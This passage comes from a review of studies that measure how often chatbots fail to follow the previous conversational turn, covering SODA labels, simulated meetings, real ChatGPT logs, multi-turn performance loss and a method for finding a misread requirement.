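According to the text, most errors were contradictions or lapses of common sense. The 19% it gives for them is a share of everything examined, faulty or not. This agrees with the table, where 14% had one fault, 12% had the other and 6% had both, so 20% had at least one, which matches 19% apart from rounding. Since 29% of the material had some fault, these two faults account for about two thirds of the faulty cases.

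The fall in irrelevance from 48% to 0% overstates the improvement. For the older chatbots, Mendonça and colleagues counted a reply as irrelevant if it was labelled as ignoring the user, irrelevant or switching topic. Finch and colleagues' rates for ignoring and irrelevance add up to 30% at most, so at least 18 percentage points must come from replies that only switched topic, which can be sensible.

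The two columns also classify faults differently. In the GPT-3.5 dialogues, "coherence" covers replies that contradict or ignore earlier information, so a reply that ignored the previous turn could count as incoherent in one column and irrelevant in the other. The change still looks real, because Mendonça and colleagues describe the coherence faults they found as contradictions, and the only irrelevant reply was a hallucination.

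They then had GPT-4 label 122,648 turns from 10,000 of the dialogues. It found no fault in 74.6% of them, a coherence fault in 6.9% and an engagement fault in 6.5%, mostly vague replies such as "ok". The final list of labels has no category for irrelevance, so these figures can't show how often replies were irrelevant. Naming a fault in the instructions matters, because Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) found in *Towards Automated Error Discovery* that GPT-4o and Phi-4 struggled to detect kinds of error that their instructions didn't mention. People who checked a sample of 200 examples accepted 86% of GPT-4's judgments about faults, but they agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.36).

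A coherence fault labelled in this dataset may not be a failure to follow the last turn. In one dialogue, Yasmine is anxious about work and her wife asks why. Yasmine answers that she might not find another job that pays as much, and adds that her current job doesn't pay well. GPT-4 labelled this a contradiction, but the reply answers the question, and someone in a badly paid job can reasonably worry about finding another that pays as much.

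GPT-3.5 also wrote both sides of each dialogue, as writers did for the Edina corpus, so the dialogues are an easier test than conversations with a person.

### Newer models continuing real meetings

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. For each of 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates, they gave a model the previous 30 turns and a summary of the earlier conversation, and had it write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. OpenAI's o4-mini then labelled ten kinds of behaviour in both the model's version and the real one.

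Three of the labels cover replies that may not follow the last turn. "Under-answering" means evading a question, as when someone asks whether a policy will raise taxes and hears that the government is focused on working families. "Off topic" means straying far from the subject, and "misunderstanding" means misinterpreting what another speaker said. The table gives the average number of each per 30 turns, with GPT-4.1 writing one turn at a time.

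| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 trained further on human meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-answering | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |

In about 9,000 turns, o4-mini labeled no answers by GPT-4.1 as evasive, compared with about 370 by people. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 mostly showed the same pattern.

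Kamoi and colleagues also had five people label 1,080 turns. o4-mini flagged 38 of these turns for under-answering, while the people flagged 17 on average, so the table's rate for human speakers is probably too high. But even though o4-mini flags too many turns, it flagged none of GPT-4.1's, which is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 rarely under-answers. The figures for misunderstanding are much less reliable, because the five people's counts did not correlate with one another.

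The extra training on human meetings brought back evasive answers. Prompts had a similar effect: when Kamoi and colleagues listed the ten behaviours and asked for them at the rate in the preceding conversation, the models generally produced far too many. In one of GPT-5.1's simulated meetings, a professor denies proposing to change some probabilities, and a student immediately asks whether they would be changing them a bit. The failure rate therefore depends on a model's prompt and training, and a chatbot told to play a distracted friend could fail much more often.

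The study shares a weakness with SODA in that the model generated every speaker's turns. The model could avoid misunderstandings partly because it had written most of the turns it was replying to.

### Failures that users don't point out

The largest of these studies of real users is *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). It covers 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

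"Failure" here includes wrong facts and unfinished tasks, so the 63% is not the rate of replies that fail to follow the last turn. The closest category is the "silent mismatch", in which the reply serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody objects. For example, someone who has missed the last bus wants a way home, and the chatbot clearly explains how to complain to the bus company. Silent mismatches were among the most common failures.

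To label each conversation, three models first tagged it with signals, such as whether the user had corrected the chatbot. Opus 4.6 then judged it from a summary of the tags, without reading the conversation. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of judgments about failure when both used the summaries, and on 86% when both read the conversations. The 94% is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because both models started from the same summary.

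Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the user messages from 2,000 conversations, each made up of one message and one reply. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The table shows some of the tags for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Tag | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts off topic | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes an unstated assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Answers without asking for clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
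| Gives more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 never drifted off topic in 2,000 replies, but one reply in ten rested on an unstated assumption about what the user wanted. These results may be biased because Opus 4.6 judged its own replies and those of a model from the same family. The test also covers only opening messages, so it doesn't measure whether a model follows the last turn later in a conversation. Many of the messages were requests for work, such as writing or code, rather than social talk.

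These studies do not cover today's leading chatbots. The newest models with labelled replies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest with labelled replies from multi-turn conversations are GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4. The trend suggests that current chatbots rarely ignore the last turn, but a direct measurement would be better evidence.

### A haircut in the wrong order

None of these studies labels discourse relations, so their failure rates can't be broken down by contingency, comparison, expansion and temporal relations. Individual examples can still show which relation went wrong.

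In a SODA dialogue, a customer asks for a completely different haircut. The stylist suggests starting with a shorter style and adds, "We can always go longer if you change your mind." The reply is fluent, friendly and on topic, but GPT-4 marked it as a lapse of common sense and gave it 2 out of 5.

The suggestion of a shorter style follows from Ani's request. The stylist's next sentence gives a reason to start short, which is that they can undo a short cut later, so the relation is contingency. But cutting only makes hair shorter, so the reason supports the opposite advice, to start long.

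Swapping "shorter" and "longer" would make the reply sensible without changing the word counts, and a program that labels relations could find a reason in both versions.

The stylist's mistake is between two sentences of one reply, but the same kind of mistake can occur between turns. For example, someone might say "I missed the last bus home" and the chatbot might reply "Don't worry, there'll be another in twenty minutes". This would be a good reply to "I missed the bus home". It is meant as a concession, like "The trains run until two", but "last" means there isn't another bus.

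Errors in the cause or order of events are most likely to fall under lapses of common sense (12% of the GPT-3.5 material). That category also includes other lapses, such as a character spoiling a surprise party. Contradictions don't fit neatly into any of the four classes, since a speaker often contradicts something said many turns earlier.

Repetition and excessive length are easier to classify. A reply that restates the previous turn or adds unwanted detail usually has an expansion relation to that turn, so it follows but adds little of use. These faults seem to have become more common as irrelevant replies declined. GPT-4.1 repeated itself more than people did, and Sonnet 4.6 gave too much detail more often than the older models did.

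### Losing information over many turns

A chatbot can respond well to the last turn and still fail to use what the user said earlier. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this failure on tasks with scorable answers, such as maths problems and code. They split each request into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

One of their problems asks how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting early and gives the target of 60 last, a chatbot that answers "three hours" has used the last turn correctly but ignored the earlier turn about melting.

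All 15 models did worse when the request was spread over a conversation, by 39% on average. On maths, GPT-4.1 scored 91.7% with the original question, 89.7% with the question split into pieces but sent in a single message, and 70.7% when the pieces arrived over several turns. Rewording the question therefore explains little of the loss.

Laban and Hayashi also ran each conversation ten times. A model's 90th-percentile score was only 16% lower than with a single message. But the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same request could succeed on one attempt and fail badly on another.

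The paper traces the loss to models that answer too early, guess missing details, and then rely on their own earlier answers. The models also lost track of the middle turns and gave too much weight to the first and last, which is nearly the opposite of failing to follow the last turn.

Another experiment supports this reading. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four tasks when the details came one at a time, and 76.6% when a final message repeated all of them. That was still below the 90.9% it scored when it had all the details from the start, perhaps because its earlier wrong answers remained in the context.

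The two failures are hard to separate in short conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the request was split into only two pieces. To answer well, they had to combine the last turn with the one before it, so they were partly failing to relate adjacent turns.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but perform worse because they misunderstand what users mean. Their method for preventing these misunderstandings significantly reduced the loss in performance across several models.

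More recent tests still find a loss, though it isn't inevitable:

- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, so the whole fall need not come from losing the thread.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests models that can look up documents. Looking things up did not remove the loss, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.
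- *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests newer models on understanding long dialogues. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 came top. Kimi K3, in third place, scored 74.2% on one measure and only 35.9% on a stricter one. Letting models reason before answering helped, but it helped least with holding back when it was too early to act.

None of these results shows how often replies fail to follow the last turn. A low score can come from a wrong fact, a forgotten requirement or a misread message, and each needs a different fix.

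### How one misread turn affects later ones

A failure between adjacent turns can also cause a failure over many turns. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that asks a traveller what departure time would suit. The traveller says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records that the flight must leave before six. The error is in a temporal relation, and a reply offering a 4:30 p.m. flight would still be fluent and on topic.

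After the assistant gets one requirement wrong, every later suggestion excludes the flight the traveller wants, even if the assistant responds sensibly to each new requirement, such as a direct flight or a lower price. When the traveller finally rejects a suggestion, the rejection doesn't show which requirement the assistant got wrong.

Morosini and colleagues developed a method, Loci, for finding the error. After a rejection, a program estimates the probability b(x) that each remaining option x is the one the user wants, giving more weight to options that fit most of the recorded requirements. It then scores each requirement i by

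cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) · (1 − kᵢ(x))

Here kᵢ(x) is 1 if the requirement allows option x and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the total probability of the options the requirement rules out. Suppose flights after six have a combined probability of 0.7, and flights with a change have 0.2. The recorded departure time, which rules out flights after six, scores 0.7 and the requirement for a direct flight scores 0.2, so the departure time is the better one to check. Depending on the score, the program keeps the requirement, asks the user to confirm it, or deletes it.

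They tested this in a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B both asked the questions and played the user. Misreadings arose without any prompting. After a wrong guess, Loci reached the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative, depending on the subject. It also did better than asking Llama to find its own mistake, needing 41% fewer turns on average when both methods checked each suspect requirement with the user.

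The method works only when a program can list every option the user might want, as it can with flights. A program can rarely do this in open-domain conversation. Someone who says they missed the last bus might want a lift, a place to stay or sympathy, and a chatbot that guesses wrong may get no clear rejection to learn from.
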